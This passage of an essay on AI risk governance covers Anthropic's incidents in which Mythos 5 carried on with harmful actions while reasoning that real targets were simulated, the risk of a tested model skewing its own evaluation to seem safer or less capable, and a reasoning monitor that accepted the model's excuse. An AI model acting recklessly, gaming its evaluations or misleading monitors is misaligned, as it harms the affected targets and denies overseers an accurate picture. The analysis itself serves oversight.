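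Anthropic's first explanation was also too favourable. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, reasoning that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, and regrets relying on the models' statements about what they believed. It misjudged the cause at first despite having complete records of harm that had already happened, and someone judging a model before launch has less evidence than that.

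### When AI does part of the assessment

Anthropic's staff were short of time, so they used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful aims could have used that access to make itself look safer or less capable. Anthropic considered the danger from Opus 4.6 small, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That reason is somewhat circular if the model also helped to run the tests for those aims.

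Assessments can also go wrong in a more ordinary way, without bad intentions. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. If one of those changes breaks a test, the model may score low on a dangerous skill it has, and the executive who reads the summary will not know. An engineer who approves a model's repairs the night before a deadline is in much the same position as the professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

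Removing AI from the work is not realistic. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 years of full-time work.

The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of the share the search detects, as planting wrong decisions does for human reviewers.

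The earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had also relied on AI, and it missed a whole set of relevant records. Staff found them while gathering material for METR to examine, so having an outside reviewer helped even before METR had read anything.

AI reviewers can also share the mistakes of the models they review. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the same behaviour reliably.

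Someone asked to accept a risk could reasonably demand to know which parts of the assessment were written, run or interpreted by the model being tested. They could also demand that people or another developer's model redo a sample of those parts. These checks would take time, and the model was used because time was short.

### Two models that developers held back

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview more cautiously than any of its earlier models. In February 2026, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair its flaws first.

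Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it to hold the model back, and it rated the catastrophic risks covered by that policy as low. Its executives withheld the model on their own judgement. People who want an accountable decision-maker can cite this as a case of one refusing when no rule required it. But the policy would also have allowed the same executives to release the model.

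Outside evidence supports much of the stated reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models.

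The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the rise may reflect how much searching the organisations did. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, they got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That arguably strengthens the case for the restriction, since an attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them, and exploiting them had been the harder skill to get from a model.

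The restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient in April. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release because of the government's export controls. It is hard to judge from outside whether nine weeks was long enough to develop adequate safeguards, but Anthropic had delayed the launch and attached conditions to it, without refusing to launch.

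OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework requires. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions and restarted the main one on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was a few weeks late and would go to a small group first.

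The wording of the two companies' rules mattered. Under OpenAI's framework, doubt about Astra was enough to slow it down. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic had similar doubts about a different ability, judged that the model was probably below the threshold, and released it with an additional report. Neither company gave up a model it had planned to sell. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both were slowing or limiting some releases, "but neither is stopping".

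*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refusal may also achieve little if a competitor launches instead. Mythos Preview's estimated lead of seven months suggests that a two-month delay could help defenders before rivals caught up, but a one-year delay probably could not unless other developers agreed to wait too.

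### Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice

Officials knew what was wrong with the Australian government's Robodebt scheme before launch, and the government launched it anyway. The software was far simpler than a modern AI model, so nobody could blame the result on technology too complicated to understand.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a person could not explain a difference, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system would then flag the income in those 13 fortnights as undeclared, and the department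 would demand money back. People had to prove that they did not owe it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Early in 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need new legislation. A few weeks later, cabinet approved a version stating that no new legislation was needed.

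The commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected that finding. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the top official at Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, aware that the minister wanted it and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

The government also missed later opportunities to stop. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the averaging method in 2017, and the government neither appealed nor stopped using it. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but Social Services left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had made unlawful claims of about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people and collected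 about A$750 million of that. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The public paid for most of the consequences, through refunds and compensation. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Some of those still employed received reprimands, fines or a demotion, but the commission could not punish those who had left. Nobody had to answer for the decision until almost a decade after the lawyers' advice.

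Requiring a signature might not have changed the outcome. Campbell ran the department that proposed the scheme and, according to the commission, already knew enough to object. The lawyers who saw the problem had no authority to stop the project. Requiring the department to attach the legal advice to its proposal might have done more, because cabinet ministers would have read the warning and could not have claimed later that nobody told them.

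### What the public records show about compliance

To find out how often officials ignore warnings, researchers have to look beyond one scandal to how many organisations carry out the required assessments and what happens afterwards.

In Canada, a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University published a register in 2024 that listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them in the federal government. Departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments at the time. Many of the other tools may not have needed one, because the directive requiring assessments does not cover every automated tool, and it exempted national security systems and systems in place before April 2020. But an outsider could not tell which tools were exempt and which ones departments had failed to assess.

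A New York City law has the same weakness. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that they found 18 audits, or fewer than 5%. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement or outweighs it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit may have broken the law, concluded that it was exempt, or not used such a tool at all.

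A state review suggests that some companies that published no audit were breaking the law. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that its auditors had found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The law also does not forbid employers to use a tool that did badly in a published audit.

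American federal agencies face the same difficulty with the inventories and waivers they must publish. An agency with few waivers may have met the requirements for high-impact systems, or may have classified few systems as high-impact. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to check a sample of the systems the agency left out of that category.

None of these records shows whether an assessment ever led someone to cancel or change a system, which is the more important question. A Canadian assessment gives the department's final answers. For instance, Canada's immigration department built study-permit software that cannot refuse anyone, but the published assessment does not show whether it prompted that choice or only described it.

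### The refusals that nobody publishes

Suppose one department considers 100 systems. Its officials refuse 15, the project teams abandon another 25 after awkward questions, and 60 go ahead. A second department considers 60 systems and approves them all. Each publishes 60 assessments and 60 approvals, so an outsider couldn't tell from the records that the first department had stopped 40 projects.

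The refusals that become public are not typical. A company may gain attention by announcing that a model is too powerful to release, but a benefits agency gains nothing by admitting that it paid for a faulty screening tool and then dropped it. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a full safety report without making the model generally available. Nobody outside the developers knows how many other models they abandoned, or whether safety was a reason.

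Medical research had a similar problem, because companies tended to publish trials that succeeded and not those that failed. In 2005 leading journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, so that others could see which trials had gone unpublished. A register of AI systems could work the same way if organisations entered each project when its assessment began. The entry would later record whether the project went ahead, changed, stalled or stopped, as well as who decided, when, and the main reason. AI developers would also need to enter hazardous tests and models that only employees use, since a register of releases would have left out OpenAI's prototype. Companies could still enter every project but delay publishing commercially sensitive details for a year or two.

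Canada already collects some of the information such a register would need, because departments answer its questionnaire twice. If they published both versions, readers could see whether a team had added human review, dropped a doubtful source of data or only gained another mitigation point. Readers could also see the influence of an official who never formally refuses a proposal because teams fix their proposals before submitting them.

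Teams could get round a register by asking for an informal opinion first and registering only the projects that were likely to pass. Auditors could look for this by comparing the register with contracts and budgets, where a project usually appears before anyone assesses its risk.

A register still would not show whether the refusals were right, because a system that never runs has no harms or benefits to record. In some cases, departments could find out by running a refused tool on old claims whose correct outcomes they know, without affecting anyone. If the tool would have wrongly rejected thousands of disabled people, the official who refused it could show that result to a minister who complained about the delay. The department would have a reason to reconsider if the tool would have done better than the claims officers.
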